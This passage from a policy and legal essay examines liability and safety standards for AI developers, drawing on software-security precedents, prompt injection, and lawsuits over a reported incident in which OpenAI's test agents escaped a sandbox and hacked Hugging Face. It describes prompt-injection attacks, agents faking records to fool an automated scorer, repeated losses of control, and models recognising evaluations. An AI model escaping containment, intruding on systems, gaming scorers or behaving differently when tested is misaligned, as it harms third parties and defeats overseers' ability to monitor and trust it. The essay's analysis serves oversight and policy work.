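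That flaw is the kind of mistake software companies mean when they call bugs inevitable. The board counted it among Microsoft's errors, but most of its criticism concerned decisions that had left the company exposed to such a mistake. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing keys of this type by hand, but stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. If Microsoft had kept replacing them, the stolen key would not have worked in 2023.

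The board also asked Microsoft's competitors how they protected their own systems. Google replaced keys automatically where it could and kept a record of the passes it issued, which lets a company reject forged ones. Amazon and Oracle used different designs that also made passes harder to forge or reuse. Every protection the board recommended was already in use by at least one major cloud company, so Microsoft could not argue that they were impossible. Although the board learned about these systems largely from the competitors, who had an interest in looking careful, it could compare Microsoft with real companies rather than an imagined perfect one.

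The board accepted that any one of Microsoft's failings "might be understandable". But it concluded from all of them together that the company's security culture was inadequate and that the breach "was preventable and should never have occurred".

The board also criticised how Microsoft had explained the theft of the key. In September 2023 the company published a post saying the key had probably been stolen from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but did not correct the post for six months. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who think a company has found the cause of a breach will also think it can prevent another. Legislators can be falsely reassured in the same way when an AI developer tells them the cause of an incident before it has finished investigating.

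When Smith testified to the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2024, he accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. He had little choice, but the admission also carried less financial risk than it would have in court, because the board could not fine anyone. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant efforts by Microsoft to improve its security. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

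In September 2024, CrowdStrike testified to a House subcommittee about a failure that involved no attacker. That July, the security company had sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a twenty-first piece of data when only twenty existed, and the company's checking tool had missed the error. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, apologised and said CrowdStrike now released such updates in stages. The company had chosen to send the faulty update to all its customers at once. A staged release would have limited the damage, even though some errors will get past any checking tool.

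### From accepting flaws to requiring good practice

In 2002, long before the breach, Bill Gates emailed all Microsoft staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". The review board quoted this email 22 years later and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". A company can abandon a voluntary priority when its leaders or its market change, and outsiders may learn of it only after a breach.

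In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners began a "secure by design" campaign, which asked manufacturers to build security into products instead of leaving customers to add it, and to eliminate whole classes of flaw instead of patching them one at a time. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a pledge with seven goals, such as reducing the use of default passwords, but the pledge set no penalty for missing a goal. The Biden administration had also proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, while acknowledging that even the best companies could not prevent every flaw. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office.

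The European Union went further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets binding security rules for software and devices that contain it. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and deal with those that emerge later, but the Act does not require products to be flawless. Manufacturers must also assess whether each product meets the rules and keep the technical documents for at least ten years, according to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

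A manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month.

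Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that the reporting duty depends on what the manufacturer knows, not on whether a flaw exists. The duty covers old products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, but manufacturers do not have to search them for flaws. This avoids punishing a company for something it could not have known, but it could also reward a company for not looking, which was Neumann's worry in 1998. The separate duty to handle vulnerabilities reduces that temptation, but only while the company still supports the product.

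A similar rule for AI could require a developer to report within 24 hours of learning that its agents had left a sandbox without permission. OpenAI's staff saw signs of this in late May 2026, about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The European Act would probably not have applied, because it covers products on the market and these agents were taking an internal test.

### Prompt injection

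AI has added a software flaw, prompt injection, that nobody has found a patch for. An attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them instead of its user's. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026.

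The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had explained the difficulty in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a database command into a box meant for a name, for example, and the database carries it out. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

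A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as untrusted or train the model to give it less weight, but the model may still treat part of it as an instruction. David C concluded that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

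OpenAI reached much the same conclusion two weeks later. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams that target people. OpenAI had trained an AI model to invent attacks, try them on a simulated version of the browser's agent and learn from the results. In one test, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks the model had found.

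Such training can make attacks much rarer. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 97.13% for resisting instructions hidden in outside content. If that means 2.87% of attacks succeed, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 24 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice them, but a low failure rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying.

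Both OpenAI and the NCSC therefore advise developers to limit what a successful attack can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software caps refunds regardless of what the worker believes. David C similarly recommends giving a model that reads a stranger's text no more power than the company would give that stranger. He also advises developers to log what the system does and to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

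OpenAI has built some of these limits. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional mode that restricts browsing to saved copies of pages and turns off some other features, so that a hijacked model has fewer ways to send a user's data to an attacker. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the mode looked "really good". He also quoted OpenAI explaining that hidden instructions could still reach the model and make its answers less accurate.

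OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available to people with free accounts. Microsoft, by contrast, had charged extra for the logs that the State Department used to discover the 2023 breach, a practice the review board wanted to end. But OpenAI says most users do not need Lockdown Mode. It also asks users of the Atlas agent to take precautions, such as staying logged out of websites where possible and checking each action before they confirm it. The secure-by-design campaign was meant to relieve customers of this kind of work.

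Governments have taken a stricter view of where companies should use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, including CISA and the NCSC, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access to data or critical systems. David C likewise wrote that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model. OpenAI agrees that the problem will probably last, but it hopes people will come to trust an agent with their browser as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague". Legislators who hear that prompt injection is unsolved should therefore ask which uses the company thinks are too dangerous for now.

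### Where patching stops working

Engineers can usually find and correct the faulty code once they know about an ordinary software flaw. Within about three weeks of the State Department's warning, Microsoft fixed the error that had let a consumer key open government accounts. A model's tendency to deceive has no single faulty line to correct, and it is hard to confirm that retraining has worked because the model may recognize when it is being tested.

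But a known fix doesn't help customers until companies use it. Although researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches. In 2023 criminals still used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from thousands of organisations. So some of the harm that software companies called inevitable came from their delay in using remedies they already had. AI companies have no complete remedy for deception, but they too can be slow to use the safeguards they have. For example, OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

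AI companies also have fewer outsiders to share the blame with. Foreign spies attacked SolarWinds and Microsoft, and a prompt injection attack needs someone to write the hidden instructions. But a model can deceive its user without outside help, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's own agents were the attackers.

Software security's defences apply to AI agents better than its patches do. The six agencies list deception and changed behaviour during testing alongside prompt injection, and they recommend limiting an agent's access to guard against all of them. A cap on refunds limits the loss whether a customer has tricked the agent or the agent is pursuing a goal of its own. But the cap is itself software and may contain flaws. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a flaw in ordinary software that the company had not known about. As models get better at finding such flaws, developers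 can rely less on any single barrier.

The review board's method would still work for AI, because it does not depend on whether anyone can fix the underlying flaw. The board interviewed 20 organisations and compared Microsoft's precautions with those of its competitors. The researchers OpenAI invited examined neither its safeguards nor its competitors'. A similar board for AI could ask Anthropic, Google and Meta whether they monitor their own hacking tests and what happens when an alarm goes off. If those companies had already been using protections that OpenAI did not use, OpenAI could not blame the state of the science.

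## What an unsolved problem means in liability law

The Cyber Safety Review Board judged Microsoft against its competitors. A court can go further and find a whole industry careless, so a company does not defeat a negligence claim just by showing that every developer has the same problem. The best-known American authority for this is *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats.

### Negligence when a whole industry lags

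In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey and two barges sank. Several other tugs had heard broadcast weather warnings and sheltered, but these two had no working radios. Their owner pointed out that hardly any tug companies supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and he held the tugs' owner liable.

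The owner could not have stopped the gale, but Hand asked why the tugs lacked a cheap device that would have kept them out of it. Similarly, a court would not call an AI developer negligent for failing to use an alignment method that does not exist, but it could ask why the developer had not monitored its agents. OpenAI would find that question harder to answer than the tug owner did, because it already monitored its models' reasoning in other work.

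Hand later expressed the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. The expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a test of AI agents has a 5% chance of ending in an intrusion that would cost another company $100 million, for an expected loss of $5 million (the figures here are invented). A $2 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.05% and the expected loss to $50,000. The developer could avoid $4.95 million of expected loss by spending $2 million, so leaving the safeguard out is careless even though nobody knows how to train a model that never breaks out.

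The hundredfold cut matches the best result in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, but the conclusion would hold for a much weaker safeguard. Lowering the chance only from 5% to 3% would still save $2 million, enough to cover the safeguard's cost. The starting risk matters more. If the chance of an intrusion were 1%, even a perfect safeguard would save only $1 million, and a careful company could decide against it. In a real case, the two sides would probably argue mostly about what risk the company should have foreseen. OpenAI's three warnings between May and July would count against it on that question.

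A claimant must also prove that the missing precaution would have made a difference. The barge owners could point to the tugs that had heard the forecast and sheltered. Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's estimate that monitoring would have caught the agents in time, though that estimate assumed the improved August version. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could rule out recovering much of the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion.

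### Product liability and the safer alternative

Someone injured by a product can sue its maker over the design. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, treats a design as defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. A claimant who can only say that an AI model should not have deceived anyone will probably fail this test, because nobody can point to a model that never deceives people.

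But the alternative does not have to be a perfect model. A claimant could propose the same model with a filter, a cap on refunds or a second model that checks risky actions. A rival's product can also serve as an alternative, as Senator Blackburn implied when she compared Gemma with Gemini. California makes the claimant's task easier, because once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

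The state-of-the-art defence is the argument that a maker is not liable for a danger that nobody could have discovered or prevented at the time. States differ on how far they accept it. In 1982 the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let asbestos companies use it, even assuming that nobody could have known of the danger. Two years later the court limited that ruling to the facts of that case.

Companies that describe deception as a known, unsolved problem can still use this defence to argue that nobody could have prevented the harm, but they can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the danger when their own researchers have written about it publicly.

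The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the maker still controlled it. This defence does not cover a defect that the maker knew about but could not fix.

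The Directive lets member states remove this defence. They can keep existing national rules that exclude it, or adopt new ones for particular types of product if the rules serve the public interest and are proportionate. Under the previous 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. A government that wanted AI developers to pay for undiscoverable defects could try to pass such a rule for AI systems.

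A developer still has an argument under the Directive, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If everyone knows that chatbots invent facts, the developer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect one that doesn't. This argument would be more persuasive if a chatbot got a birthday wrong than if an agent attacked a stranger's computers. The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it.

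American product liability law also fits the July attack badly. OpenAI never sold the research model that most of the agents ran on, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward, but that case concerned an app already available to the public.

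### When the admission becomes the accusation

A company that says nobody can control a danger invites the question of why it created the danger. If no safeguard existed for the invented test, the test would still carry an expected loss of $5 million to other people, and a careful developer would not run it for results worth only $3 million. Judges seldom decide negligence cases this way, because they can assess a missing monitor more easily than the social value of a research programme. But product law has a similar idea, that selling a product can be wrong even if nobody can make it safer, because it is so dangerous and has so little use.

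Four nonprofits made this argument against the whole industry on 12 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco and asked a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on the executives' own warnings of catastrophe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also lists incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits treat the fact that every developer has the problem as a reason to stop all of them.

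By 13 November, no court had ruled on these claims and no defendant had responded. Judges are used to weighing one company's precautions, but the freeze the nonprofits want would require a judge to weigh the dangers of advanced AI against its benefits for everyone who uses it. A court may well leave that choice to legislators. Executives who publicly asked for a slowdown can also say they wanted the government to bind their competitors too, which an order from one state court might not do.

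### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer who tells legislators that no amount of care can prevent a dangerous failure comes close to saying that its technology meets the second condition. Blaming a missing safeguard would instead give a court reason to apply negligence. Hugging Face suffered no physical harm, however, so the existing rule would probably not have covered the July attack.

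At the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley asked why the law should not simply make developers pay, under the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that negligence, product liability and deceptive-practice laws might already apply, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred a clearer statute. He added that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts by itself. He urged senators to consider strict liability where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

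Hawley's principle is much broader than Ohm's proposal. Hugging Face could recover its losses under Hawley's principle, but it could do so under Ohm's proposal only if a court counted a website for sharing AI models as critical infrastructure.

The hypothetical test illustrates the main argument for strict liability. A developer that buys the $2 million safeguard has met the negligence standard, so if the harm still occurs, which has a 0.05% chance, the victim bears the $100 million loss. Strict liability moves that loss to the developer, which chose to run the test and gets whatever benefit it brings. The developer then has a reason to look for a better safeguard and to consider running the test less often. The court also no longer has to decide what was scientifically possible, when the developer holds most of the evidence on that question.

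Some objections to strict liability concern incentives. A developer might run fewer of the hacking tests that reveal how dangerous its models are. It might also report fewer incidents, since each report could require it to pay compensation. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public, so a strict liability law would probably need a separate duty to report. A victim who is sure of compensation may also take less care. OpenAI's agents got in partly by using leaked Hugging Face credentials. Courts can reduce the award when the victim was careless.

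Very large harms are a more serious difficulty, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The threat of a $500 billion judgment deters a company worth $50 billion no more than a $50 billion judgment would. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but no insurer could cover the catastrophes that AI executives describe, so legislators would have to prevent them.

Senator Joni Ernst said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and Senator Gary Peters worried that American developers would lose ground if China did not adopt similar limits. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose at home. Liability raises a developer's costs without ordering it to stop, so the concern about losing ground to China is a weaker objection to liability than to a pause. It would be stronger if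 a few large damages awards could stop an American company from training new models.

### The first suits over the Hugging Face attack

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law and wants a court order against further unauthorised access. It does not ask for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

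LASST relies on a California law in force since 1 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law, which bars a developer or user of AI from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. The law allows other defences, including arguments about causation and what the company could have foreseen, so a developer may still argue that nobody could have prevented a failure.

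The anti-hacking law covers only someone who *knowingly* gains access without permission. OpenAI says it did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended. LASST argues that employees caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth, which is harder to prove than carelessness. LASST's strongest evidence is the decision to resume testing on 7 July, although OpenAI had put partial fixes in place over the previous two days.

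LASST must also show that it has standing to sue, because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not joined the case. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes LASST's argument more plausible.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have this difficulty, because state law lets him sue on the public's behalf. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued on 16 November. He calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers the community, and wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI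 replied that he appeared to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

That reply repeats the shared claim, this time to a court and the public instead of a committee. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta objects that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The reply doesn't answer that objection, though it would be a good answer if he had sued OpenAI for having misaligned models. OpenAI would need to show that its rivals ran equally dangerous tests with equally little monitoring, and after *The T.J. Hooper* even that might not be enough.

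Bonta also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. House members had asked for such a figure in August and had not received one. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of most of the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how many were serious.

Other states are further behind or are pursuing different harms. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attorneys general of Alabama and Montana and a coalition of states have opened inquiries into the attack. Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June, and its claims include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. *Another Week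 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight more states announced on 14 October. Those suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users, for example from dangerous medical advice, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### When a safety promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, confirmed in the autumn that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. It has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

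Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so it could win a case with evidence that falls far short of proving the kind of fraud Judge Kessler found in the tobacco industry.

The FTC has dealt with an unsolvable problem before. In 2012 it sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into the company's systems three times and took payment details from more than 600,000 customers. No company can guarantee that hackers will never get in, and the FTC did not demand that. It alleged that Wyndham had promised reasonable protection while storing card numbers in readable text and using easily guessed passwords. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the agency could pursue weak security as an unfair practice,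 and Wyndham settled.

Bonta's deception claim against OpenAI follows the same pattern. He alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while it removed protections from experimental models and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's admission that its chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the ExploitGym runs supports his claim. Much would depend on the exact words of each promise. A promise of "robust" monitoring is harder to prove false than a statement like "We monitor all our tests," because the company can dispute what "robust" means.

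OpenAI could respond that it had warned the public for years that its models might misbehave. Such warnings make it harder to argue that the company hid the danger, and in this respect describing alignment as an open problem protects a company better than a confident promise would. But a general warning does not correct a specific false statement. A customer who reads that alignment is unsolved will still reasonably believe a statement that OpenAI constantly monitors its experiments.

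Bonta also uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including a November research report that found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If courts treat such research as proof of guilt, companies will have a reason to publish less of it. Courts could reduce that danger by treating a published finding as evidence of what the company knew, and then asking what it did with that knowledge.

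## What safety standards can require for misalignment and deception

Legislators can set requirements for developers before anyone is harmed, whereas courts usually act afterward. Legislators can choose among four main kinds of rule, each of which depends on a different assumption about the state of the science.

A disclosure rule makes a developer publish what it does and what it finds. Legislators can require this even if tests for deception are poor, because a company can still describe how it tests. A process standard prescribes steps, such as monitoring every agent that can run code. Legislators need good reason to think a step helps, but it doesn't have to work every time. An outcome standard limits how often or how badly a product may fail, as exhaust limits do for cars. It requires a measurement that competent testers can repeat, which the Sixth Circuit found missing in the Chrysler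 crash-test case. A limit on development forbids a company to train, use or release a model until there is enough evidence that doing so is safe. Legislators can impose one before that evidence exists, but somebody has to decide which models it covers and what evidence would be enough to lift it.

The open-problem framing makes some of these rules seem more natural than others. A legislator who hears that nobody can stop models from deceiving people will probably give up on an outcome standard and may settle for disclosure. Jack Clark recommended roughly that in 2025, when he asked for transparency and said it was too early to mandate outside checks. In 2023, Malo Bourgon argued from a bleaker version of the same premise and asked for limits on development. In either case, process standards are easy to overlook because they concern safeguards rather than the root problem that the framing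 describes. But safeguards that OpenAI already used elsewhere could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### What current laws and codes demand

California began by requiring disclosure. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He objected that it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He then convened experts, who recommended transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The resulting law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

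*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends gathering evidence before passing further laws. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must follow that framework, but the law does not set a level of safety that the framework has to achieve.

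Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One kind of incident involves a model that turns "deceptive techniques" on its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Three conditions narrow this:

- The model must deceive its developer, so lying to customers does not count.
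- The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law did not require it to report the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and its agents faked records mostly to fool an automatic scorer. California's attorney general could reply that agents able to break into another company's systems had demonstrated a materially greater risk. The exception for evaluations might not help OpenAI, since the company designed the test to elicit hacking rather than deception. No court has settled how to read these provisions.

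A large developer's duty to follow its own framework may prove more useful. If Rep. Greg Casar's letter was right that OpenAI released a model in February without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework prescribed, the company may have broken that duty. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size. A company can also lower its risk of a violation by promising less in its framework.

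SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A developer could honestly tell legislators that it cannot prevent deception without violating this rule, but if the deception posed a catastrophic risk, it would violate the rule by denying a method it knew to work.

Checking compliance is difficult. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the attorney general. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in January 2027 will contain only anonymised totals. State officials may pass the reports to legislators, but legislators will not automatically see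 much more than the public does.

Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 may eventually help. According to Xinhua, one sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", although the company had originally opposed the law.

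New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on loss of control, one of four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess. The code lists deception as a possible source of this risk. Signatories must try to prevent a model from deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed, so the code is a kind of limit on development, although each company writes its own criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. However, the EU's AI Act separately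 requires every developer of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. The Act also gave the European Commission the power to fine these developers from August 2026.

The agreement that President Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 is also voluntary, and it largely leaves them to police themselves. It sets no penalties, but a company that publicly promised to follow it and did not might face a claim for deceiving consumers.

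A developer could comply with all four texts while its models still deceived people, which is unavoidable as long as no one can build a model that never does. It matters more that under SB 53 a developer could also comply while leaving out a safeguard it knew how to use, as long as it had never promised that safeguard in its framework.

### How many clean tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose a legislature set an outcome standard that let a model deceive someone in at most one task in 10,000. A developer would have to show that its model met the limit, and the only direct way to do that is to run the model on many tasks and count how often it deceives someone.

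Suppose a model has a chance *p* of deceiving on any one task, and the tasks are independent. The chance of no deception in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If every run is clean, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate the tester can't rule out, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. If the model deceives once, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure.

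Developers have the capacity to do this, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the runs that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the same arithmetic shows that passing would provide little assurance. If a company ran 30,000 agents with a failure rate of one in 10,000, it should expect about three failures and would have a 95% chance of at least one.

A finding of zero failures therefore means little without the number of trials. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, which is much more reassuring about common sabotage than about rare sabotage.

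The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to detect cheating and describes the resulting rates as "lower-bound estimates" because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many clean runs, or 60,000 for a limit of one in 10,000.

Independence is harder to achieve. OpenAI and Apollo Research used more than 180 test environments in their work on scheming. If a model always behaved the same way in a given environment, 30,000 runs spread over 180 environments would amount to only 180 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.01% to about 1.7%. Real models vary from run to run, so the actual bound is somewhere between those figures. UK AISI lists the limited number of scenarios as one weakness of its sabotage tests.

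### When the model suspects a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. UK AISI's latest results cast doubt on that. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December study. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

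If a regulator counted only the runs in which the model did not mention the possibility, 30,000 clean runs would fall to 1,200. Those would support an upper bound of one in 400, 25 times higher than the standard allows. The table gives the number of runs for several limits.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Total runs needed if only 4% count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7,500 |
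| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 75 million |

Even the larger totals might not be enough, since a model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down. The calculation may also be too strict, because a model that wonders whether it is being tested but acts exactly as it would in real use still provides good evidence. The important quantity is therefore how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

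Anthropic has measured part of this in its automated audits, which look inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets that influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed these signs, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

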